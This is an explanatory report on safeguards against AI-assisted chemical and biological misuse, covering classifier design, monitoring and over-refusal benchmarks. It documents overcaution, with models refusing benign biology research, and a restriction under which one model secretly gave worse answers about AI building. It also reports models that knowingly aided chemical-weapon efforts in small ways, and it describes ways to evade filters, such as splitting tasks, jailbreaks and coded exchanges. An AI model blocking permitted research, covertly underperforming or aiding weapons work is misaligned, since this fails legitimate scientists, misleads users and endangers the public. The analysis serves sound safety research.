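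By 2026 some general-purpose models had much broader limits on chemistry. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent questions about chemical as well as biological research to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Researchers reacted angrily. Anthropic had earlier run a large public test in which it asked volunteers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The classifiers Anthropic later put into its products were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

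In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in certain settings where they operate a computer. The models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapon development "in small ways", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A policy on which requests to block therefore has to cover a model's actions as well as its answers, including small actions that would not attract attention by themselves.

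AI developers could also adapt an approach from nuclear safeguards to chemistry. After testing Claude for a year, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Government specialists in chemical weapons could supply a similar list, which would capture more of an expert's judgement than a list of substances can. A classifier based on that list might work less well than the nuclear one, because far more people handle toxic chemicals in their ordinary work.

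### Hidden intent and divided tasks

Some critics argue that no filter on a model's outputs can be fully reliable, partly because it is hard to tell a user's purpose from the wording of a request. A model can take into account a user's explanation for asking, but, as Wybitul points out, a dishonest user can invent one.

Suppose that 1,000 people send the same question and one of them means harm. A filter that reads only the text has to treat them all alike. Allowing the question produces one false negative, and blocking it produces 999 false positives. A more accurate classifier would not change this, because the text doesn't show which person means harm. Making the filter immune to jailbreaks would not help either, since none of the 1,000 people is using one.

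A person can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless, and a filter that judges every answer separately may allow them all. Examining a whole conversation or an account's history helps, but the developer still cannot see what the same person reads in a library or asks another company's model. Wybitul proposes sorting knowledge into components and requiring credentials for the sensitive ones. He concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of components that harmless work also requires.

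The argument proves that a filter working from text alone cannot separate every harmful request from every harmless one. A developer can still stop harmful requests by drawing a broad line that blocks a question for everyone, including honest users. The argument is also weak for requests that hardly any honest person would make, such as those in OpenAI's weaponisation category. Most novices lack the knowledge to divide a project and recombine the results, so that part of the argument applies mainly to trained scientists. The argument does not show how much dangerous help lies in the overlap between honest and malicious requests, which is an empirical question.

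Developers reply that a filter can be useful without being perfect. Anthropic considered whether its safety standard required measures that were 100 per cent effective, and concluded that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It aimed instead to make misuse substantially harder. In its chemical weapons test, the safeguards at least slowed down the volunteers who needed about 50 hours to get eight answers.

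OpenAI has set a more demanding goal. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said stopping 99 per cent of harmful uses would not be enough, and even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He also wanted human monitors to find what the automated systems missed and act before it led to harm. The filter would then not have to be nearly perfect by itself.

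A rough calculation suggests that monitoring blocked requests can stop most attackers who need many answers, even if the filter is leaky and the reviewers are fairly inattentive. Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of harmful requests at random, and an attacker needs 30 separate answers. The attacker will have to make about 3,000 attempts, of which the filter will block about 2,970. If each blocked attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of leading a reviewer to shut the attacker out for good, the attacker has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 30 answers.

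This result assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently and that they look suspicious. A universal jailbreak would break the first assumption. Dividing a project into harmless-looking parts would break the second, because the filter would block few of them and reviewers would have little to notice. The reply is therefore convincing when applied to a novice who keeps asking for openly dangerous help, but much weaker when applied to a scientist who asks a few narrow professional questions.

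Developers can add other safeguards for this harder case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which combines training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access to vetted users and protecting the weights from theft. Shah, Irpan and colleagues would ideally remove a dangerous capability from the model altogether, but they say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this and that it might also damage useful capabilities. Monitoring already leads to some enforcement. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

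Extra safeguards help most when they use different information. A model trained to refuse and a classifier that checks its answers both work from the same text, so an honest-looking question may get past both. A check on the user's identity and employer adds information that the text does not contain, although a genuine scientist with bad intentions would pass. Suppliers of DNA and controlled chemicals can also examine what a customer is trying to buy, even if the customer's questions to the model seemed innocent.

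## Building the limits

Engineers have to turn a written policy into software that acts on each request. They usually build several layers, assuming that each will miss something. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compares such a system to slices of Swiss cheese, because a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up.

A system with every layer first checks the account, then runs a classifier on the request. The model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests, and a classifier also checks its answer. If a request sets off a classifier, the system may send it to a weaker model. Staff can later review the account's requests.

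### Account checks and the input classifier

Account checks use what the developer already knows about the user. The developer can close an account, restrict it, or exempt it from some of the limits. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This works only if the person has already done something suspicious. It can miss an attacker who opens a new account, which has no history, or borrows a colleague's account, which may have a very good one.

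The input classifier checks the request before the model starts its answer. It is well suited to catching openly dangerous requests, and stopping them at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. Anthropic also trained its first input classifier to block requests that try to set up a coded exchange, because later checks might fail to decode the answer. The main weakness of an input classifier is that it assesses the request without the model's answer. A short question about growing a virus could lead to a textbook paragraph or to a detailed protocol, which is far more useful to an attacker.

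### The model's trained refusal

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests or to leave out the dangerous detail when answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63 per cent on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. It would have scored 90 per cent if OpenAI had counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, so it held back on about 16 questions.

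Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, and the model can take the whole conversation into account when it decides whether to refuse. However, jailbreaks can still make the model comply, and refusal training has not made any model immune to them. OpenAI calls the model's own resistance one layer of its system and says that classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult in the finished product.

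Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection each layer added, using a sample of prompts that testers had written to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no safety training, the model gave a harmful amount of detail in response to about 16 per cent of these prompts. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14 per cent. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and then adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

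These figures probably understate what refusal training does in ordinary use, because the testers wrote their prompts to get past a model that already had it. The starting figure is only 16 per cent because the testers had often changed the questions so much that even an unrestricted model gave little useful detail. The comparison is better evidence for the value of classifiers against people trying hard to defeat the system.

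### The output classifier

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. It can catch dangerous content even when the request looked innocent, so it works well alongside a classifier that checks only the request.

This layer is difficult to build because chatbots show their answers a few words at a time, and the developer cannot take back what the user has already read. The classifier therefore has to make a decision at every token (a word or part of a word) without knowing how the answer will end. The software around it also has to stop a flagged answer immediately. During testing of Anthropic's first version, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

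An output classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful text whose meaning depends on the question. For example, an instruction to add the second ingredient and heat gently could come from a recipe book. This weakness led Anthropic to redesign its system in 2026.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Once a classifier has flagged a request, the developer must decide what the user gets. On Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made this depend on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged biology or chemistry request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, and the app tells the user which model answered. Programmers who use Anthropic's main API get a refusal by default, labeled with the category of the problem. They can turn on automatic fallback or write their own fallback.

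Fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, because a scientist whom the classifier wrongly flags still gets an answer. The developer can therefore use a wider safety margin than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

However, fallback is only as safe as the weaker model, because that model still answers the attacker's question. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, a 3 per cent chance with the weaker model and a 5 per cent chance with the stronger one. A perfect classifier lowers the chance from 5 to 3 per cent if it falls back to the weaker model, and to 1 per cent if it blocks the request. If the weaker model improves until it gives the attacker a 4.9 per cent chance, fallback lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

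The fallback model for Fable 5 was initially Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic sends flagged requests to its newest Opus model, so each Opus release can increase the help available to an attacker whose request is correctly flagged. By August the fallback was Opus 5, which had the best score of the nine models that *BenchBench-Protocol* tested on changing laboratory protocols. Each time the fallback model changes, the developer has to assess it as carefully as the stronger model.

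The weaker model also needs its own limits. All of Anthropic's recent leading models have narrower classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests outright, and Fable 5 has these as well as the new, broader ones. The narrow classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices, who could seek help with known weapons from either model. The broad ones keep Fable 5's extra research ability from skilled teams. Falling back to an older model suits this second purpose better, because that model can be useful to such a team without replacing a rare specialist.

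### Review of activity over time

Looking at many requests together can expose a project that someone has divided into harmless-looking parts, or an AI agent whose separate actions add up to something dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* gives the example of an agent that retrieves a paper, summarises a dataset, writes a script, queries a database and suggests an experiment. The article recommends recording the agent's original goal, its plans and changes of plan, the tools it uses, and any requests for more access or computing power. A supervisor could then see if a permitted project was drifting towards a restricted one.

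Reviewing accounts also makes the other layers more useful. A reviewer can learn little from one blocked request, but 50 from the same account are reason to look closer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) proposes investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers to fix any weaknesses found.

This review usually happens after the model has answered, so it can stop a long project but cannot take back information an attacker already has. It therefore does little against a trained scientist who needs only one or two answers, or a person who spreads the work over several companies. Detailed records also raise privacy and commercial confidentiality problems, so the article recommends keeping them for a limited time and restricting who can see them.

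### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described two generations of its classifiers in some detail. Both start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. The restricted ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. A classifier that has seen only dangerous chemistry may learn to flag all chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for avoiding too many refusals.

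A classifier learns from labelled examples, and few real examples of people seeking weapons exist. Anthropic therefore had language models write them:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests.
3. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in, since a refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
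4. Software produces variations on the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, which Anthropic adds to the training data.

Anthropic also trained the classifiers on harmless requests written by contractors, to represent what people ordinarily ask. If experts identify a new danger, the company can add a category to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for a real attacker to supply data. But the classifiers learn only what the constitution and the models that write the examples cover, so a dangerous kind of request that nobody thought to put in the rules will be missing from the training data.

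The engineers then trained two language models on this material, one to classify requests and the other to classify answers. These specialised models were cheaper to run than a general-purpose model given the rules and asked to judge each message, and the engineers could correct a weakness by adding examples of it to the training data.

Training the output classifier was harder because it has to judge unfinished answers. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. At every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the training procedure penalises it for the gap between this estimate and the label. The total penalty for one answer is

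penalty = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting the label).

The first term keeps the classifier competent at ordinary language, and λ is a number that sets how much this term counts.

When deployed, the system stops an answer as soon as one estimate passes a set threshold, and harmless text later cannot reverse that decision. Sharma and colleagues matched this in training by replacing the classifier's estimate at each token with the highest so far, so estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This improved the results but could make training unstable, because each answer then corrects the classifier only at its highest-scoring token. They therefore began with the original estimates and moved gradually to the highest so far over the first three-quarters of training.

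The finished system increased the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.7 per cent. Sharma and colleagues calculated this by applying the estimated cost of each token to a sample of real traffic, assuming an efficient implementation. They limited the increase by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they were protecting. Even smaller classifiers would have weakened the protection, because larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false positives. With this design, better protection required more compute for every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with weapons.

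### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes to the design. The first was an "exchange classifier", which judges the request and the answer together. It reads the request before the model starts answering, then reads the answer as the model writes it. An instruction to heat the second ingredient gently might look like cooking on its own, but not if the classifier can see that the question was about a toxic chemical. In tests with human attackers, this change more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities. It also used about 50 per cent more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer.

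The second change divided the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because a mistaken flag leads to a second check and the user may never notice. In Anthropic's version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent it about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange it checks, the first adds 0.33 units to every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.1. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77 per cent of the total, so any further large saving had to come from there.

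The third change replaced the small classifier with a probe, which reads numbers that the model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces a large set of intermediate values, or activations, for every token, and normally discards them once it has used them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

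p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This calculation takes far less computing than running another language model. Using Google's Gemma 3 models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

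A probe that scored single tokens would be erratic, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. One odd word then has little effect, while a harmful passage still scores consistently high. They also gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This helps when two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one becomes dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared paragraph. The weighting allows the probe to give that paragraph a low score in both answers.

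The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. This is weaker evidence than a live test because the testers could not adapt their recorded attacks to the new defence. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. In biology, that would be a serious fault if the system blocked every flagged request, but it matters less when a flag only triggers a second check.

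The probe also helps at the second stage, because it and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. For a suspicious exchange, the final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage. The table gives the compute that Cunningham and colleagues report for each version, with the earlier pair of classifiers set at 100.

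| System | What reads the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | One classifier for requests, another for answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for both together | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10 per cent | 27.8 |
| Final system | Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5 per cent | 3.5 |

Some of the reduction in compute came from newer models and better engineering. The updated second-stage classifier alone used a third of the compute of the exchange classifier it replaced.

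Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional compute at roughly 1 per cent if the system were guarding Claude Opus 4. The earlier 23.7 per cent was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Opus 4 takes more compute to run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. The relative figures in the table avoid most of this problem. Taking 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent gives about 0.8 per cent, so the claim of roughly 1 per cent is plausible.

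### Why two stages cost so little

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a first stage uses 0.5 per cent of the main model's compute and sends 2 per cent of traffic to a classifier that uses 25 per cent. The second stage then adds an average of 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 per cent, for a total of 1 per cent. Running the larger classifier on all traffic would use 25 per cent.

The saving depends on sending only a small share of traffic to the second stage. If the first stage flagged 20 per cent, the total would rise to 5.5 per cent. A low share is realistic for a general chatbot because most people ask about other subjects. If a company sold the same model only to virologists, the first stage might flag most conversations, and the two-stage design would save much less.

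The design also misses some harmful requests, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95 per cent of harmful requests and the second catches 95 per cent of those, the system catches only about 90 per cent. Engineers can reduce the number missed by making the first stage more sensitive, but the second stage then has more requests to check. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their two-classifier version, they set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal data.

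### What the companies disclose

OpenAI also checks biology requests in two stages. Its first stage determines whether content is related to biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this first stage as "a fast, topical classifier model". In OpenAI's second stage, a model trained to reason about safety examines the flagged content, according to the security company NeuralTrust's account of the GPT-5.6 models.

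A topic filter has the same advantage as Fable 5's broad limits, since a false cover story does not change the topic. But it sends every biologist's conversations to the second stage, so the running cost depends on how many biologists use the product. The second stage must also do all the separating of good biology from bad. Anthropic's approach sends fewer conversations to the second stage but relies on the component that is cheapest to run to detect that something is wrong.

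OpenAI has begun using activations too. NeuralTrust says two of the GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that monitor the model's activations and pause the answer if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then decides whether to resume. OpenAI describes these classifiers as a way to detect cyber abuse, so they may not serve the same purpose for biology. The company has sometimes published less about its biology layers than about its cybersecurity ones. The GPT-5.5 system card has separate cybersecurity subsections on safety training, the conversation monitor, enforcement against users and trust-based access, but only one subsection on biological safeguards, which is about testing.

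The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, quotes OpenAI's list of safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models: trained protections, checks during generation, signals from accounts, different levels of access, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI added that the exact configuration varied between models. It put all three models in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, so an outsider cannot tell from that label alone which safeguards a particular model has.

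Google's approach, as Shah and colleagues described it, also combines refusal training, monitoring and restricted access. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) begins by identifying the capability levels at which a model would need additional protection. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers one model under an earlier version of the framework, which includes chemical and biological risks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes activation probes as a basis for misuse classifiers that need little compute, and cites evidence that probes often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers working on Gemini have all taken up probes, which suggests that they are practical, but a weakness common to probes could affect several companies at once.

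Anthropic has published enough for other engineers to copy the general design, though Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system. The published costs and test results do not automatically apply to Fable 5, because they come from classifiers used on earlier models to detect weapons-related content. Fable 5's additional classifiers cover much broader areas of biology and chemistry.

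Outside testers can check some of the companies' claims if they can switch off individual safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the classifiers that normally block potentially hazardous biology requests so that the testers could examine the model itself. Running the same requests with the classifiers on and off shows how much of the protection comes from the classifiers and how much from the model, and therefore what would remain if either failed.

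## Measuring what the limits cost legitimate research

Every safeguard in biology sometimes stops someone doing legitimate work. A developer can easily count the requests it blocks but can't tell from the logs which ones it should have answered. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to find out by writing biology tasks, sorting them by risk, and then giving them to many models.

### One task at three levels of risk

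*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, arranged in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target changes. In one set, the model has to plan the design of a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, the target is very probably the reason.

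Fixed rules determine each target's level of risk. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity warnings. Borderline targets come from organisms that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens, or that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Dual-use targets are toxins, or come from organisms that are handled at biosafety level 4 or are on the US government's list of controlled agents.

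In May 2026 the researchers gave each prompt to each of 19 models five times. Other language models classified the responses. A response counted as a strict refusal if the model declined or switched to a different task, but not if it gave part of an answer. Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Three models, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused more than half of the benign prompts.

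A model with a low refusal rate may have good judgement, or it may answer anything. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues added 15 control prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse. These openly ask for practical help in making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95 per cent of the time, the standard the researchers had set. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts, so their willingness to help with legitimate research is not evidence that they can distinguish it from harmful requests.

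### Why refusal rates rank models wrongly

A safeguard should refuse risky requests more often than harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly and 0 for one that refuses both equally often. The table gives J for seven of the models, treating first the dual-use prompts and then the control prompts as the risky group.

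| Model | All main prompts refused (%) | Benign refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | Controls refused (%) | J, dual-use | J, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
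| Grok 4.20 | 46.3 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate, but it refuses nearly everything and hardly distinguishes a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the highest J of all 19 models.

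One difficulty with J is that someone must decide what counts as risky. The dual-use prompts all describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. A developer that wants to allow such work would count a refusal as an error, but the first version of J counts it as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores poorly on that version and second best on the second version, which uses control prompts, because it refuses almost all of the openly harmful prompts and few of the rest. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version because they consider telling apart two requests with the same framing harder and more important for biosecurity. The second version seems fairer for measuring how much the limits hinder legitimate research, though its 15 openly harmful prompts are an easy test.

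Counting only refusals also misses partial answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave to 64.3 per cent of the dual-use prompts. Of the 18 frontier models in the study (all but Llama), half refused fewer than half of these prompts but partly answered at least a tenth. A partial answer may be a full protocol with a warning attached or a harmless summary of the kind OpenAI's policy aims for. Weidener and colleagues did not examine the content closely enough to distinguish the two.

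The clearest sign that safeguards can block legitimate research unnecessarily comes from successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. Because the earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, the benchmark could not show any improvement in safety, and J fell by about 65 per cent. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. That may be too strong, because they did not test disguised requests, and catching those is one reason for a developer to make a model more cautious. But defending the change on that ground requires evidence that version 4.7 caught more of them.

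Refusal rates also varied widely across ordinary research tasks. When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models in the study refused 10.1 per cent of requests to predict its structure and 83.6 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, although only three sets of prompts covered that task. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of Claude's refusals had the same recorded reason, a safety policy, which suggests that they came from a standard filter rather than the model's assessment of each request. They think the filter responds to how directly someone could apply the result.

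In a smaller test, the researchers varied the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Even when these instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, the two Claude models tested refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. This is reasonable security, but it means that truthfully explaining their work doesn't help legitimate scientists.

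### Hazards hidden in the data

RefusalBench names the target in the prompt, so a model can identify the risk from the wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks where the wording is a poor guide to the risk. It also tests them as agents on tasks with many steps, where refusals are more disruptive because a refusal at any step can end the whole task.

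Fourteen specialists wrote the benchmark, which has two parts:

- The 61 Routine tasks come from published research. Many mention viruses, toxins or disease, and one asks for small proteins that would bind to a snake toxin, much as an antivenom developer might.
- The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional requests that read like normal laboratory work, but the attached data conceal a hazard. An agent has to analyse the data to find it.

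Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which the model uses its tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the Routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1 to 62 per cent on the Red-Team tasks, which concealed hazards. Almost every combination refused the Routine tasks more often. The difference grew as the organism's containment level rose from 1 to 3, so researchers working on more serious infections were the most affected. Level 4 had too few tasks for comparison.

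Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4 per cent. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to surface features of the text. They point out that the combinations' refusal rates on the two sets of tasks were closely related, with a correlation of 0.91.

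The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strict provider would refuse more of both sets whatever its filter responded to. Some of the gap also comes from the benchmark's design. The specialists chose Routine tasks that often contain alarming words and wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid them, so any filter that relies on wording was bound to do badly. The results show that such filters fail in this way, but do not measure how often real scientists or attackers send requests like these. Wintermute and colleagues also say that not all the Routine tasks are perfectly safe, and that a developer could reasonably refuse some.

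A second version of the test checked whether models do better when they think about the risk first. The agent had to decide whether to accept each task, without doing it, and name the danger if it refused. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the Red-Team tasks this way, against 13 per cent when they received only the request. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that few of the models' own decisions could be counted. The instructions also mentioned a possible biosecurity concern, so that warning alone may have produced the improvement.

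The models also refused more legitimate work. In one combination, GPT-5.5 rejected 20 per cent of the Routine tasks, up from 4 per cent in the ordinary test, on top of the 40 per cent that the filter had blocked. That increase could easily outweigh a gain of a few percentage points on the hidden hazards. Wintermute and colleagues expect developers to move from screening words towards reasoning about the biology. They are probably right, because only a system that analyses the data can find a danger that lies in the data. So far, there is little evidence that current models can do this without refusing more legitimate research.

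Some of the people behind the benchmark are themselves frustrated users of frontier AI. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's senior authors, as saying in May 2026 of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". This frustration may have influenced which tasks they chose to include, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

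### The launch and revision of Fable 5's limits

Neither benchmark included Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. When the newsletter's author asked Fable "What is protein?", the system switched him to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer about a day later.

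Biologists complained at once. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told Mint (*Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*) that Fable 5 would not answer anything he typed, even "hello". He suspected his earlier conversations about biology were the cause. That is plausible, because Anthropic says on a help page that its checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of past conversations, files and search results. A biologist may therefore set off the filter with a question unrelated to biology.

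Anthropic replied that it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" at first and that it was working to remove unnecessary blocks. Three days after the release, the company switched the model off because of a US government export-control order. When Fable 5 came back at the start of July, the complaints resumed. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), users posted screenshots of blocked school-level questions, and Unutmaz posted one of a blocked request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and stated that they might flag safe, routine work.

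Screenshots are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people post the absurd cases. Some of the anger in June was also about a separate restriction, under which Fable 5 would secretly give worse answers about building AI models. Within about a day, Anthropic replaced that restriction with one that openly switched to a weaker model. Still, the complaints about biology match Anthropic's own account of what it had done.

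In the weeks before August 7, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from, describing permitted uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests but left professional virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked.

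The 85 per cent reduction in fallbacks is Anthropic's own figure, and what it means for researchers depends on who was being blocked before. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks, 850 from people with everyday questions and 150 from professional researchers. A revision that eliminated only the everyday fallbacks would cut the total by 85 per cent without helping the researchers. The real mix was surely less neat, but Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology suggests that fallbacks for researchers fell by much less than 85 per cent.

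The figure also doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which is less informative than an error rate. A version of its help page that also covers the later Fable 5.1 still describes the limits as intentionally broad.

Users report similar problems in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan says a question about whether acidity changes inside infected cells was blocked. A diabetes researcher reports delays on every message and occasional blocks on harmless ones. Several contributors pay for their own accounts and say they cannot get the looser limits that OpenAI offers to approved institutions. These accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to complain, but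 they suggest that the limits may most hinder scientists whose universities cannot buy access for them.

### How a tiny refusal rate can be a large one

Developers' published refusal rates seem to contradict this. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's first production-ready classifiers on 5,000 conversations from its chatbot, the refusal rate rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor to those classifiers on real traffic in December 2025, and it refused 0.05 per cent of queries.

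The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates what the new design achieved. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the earlier type of system refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. Two of their intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. All of these figures are for narrow classifiers, not the broader ones on Fable 5.

Both numbers are averages over all chatbot users, hardly any of whom are biologists. In an invented example, 2,000 of 1,000,000 conversations concern research biology, and the system wrongly blocks 400 of those 2,000. Those 400 blocks are 0.04 per cent of all conversations, which sounds negligible, but 20 per cent of the conversations about research biology, which would make the system a poor tool for a laboratory.

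Suppose that two of the million conversations were malicious and the system caught both. It would have blocked 402 conversations, 400 of them by mistake, so only about 1 in 200 blocks would be correct. Biologists doing legitimate research would see only the mistaken blocks, even though the safeguard had stopped every attacker.

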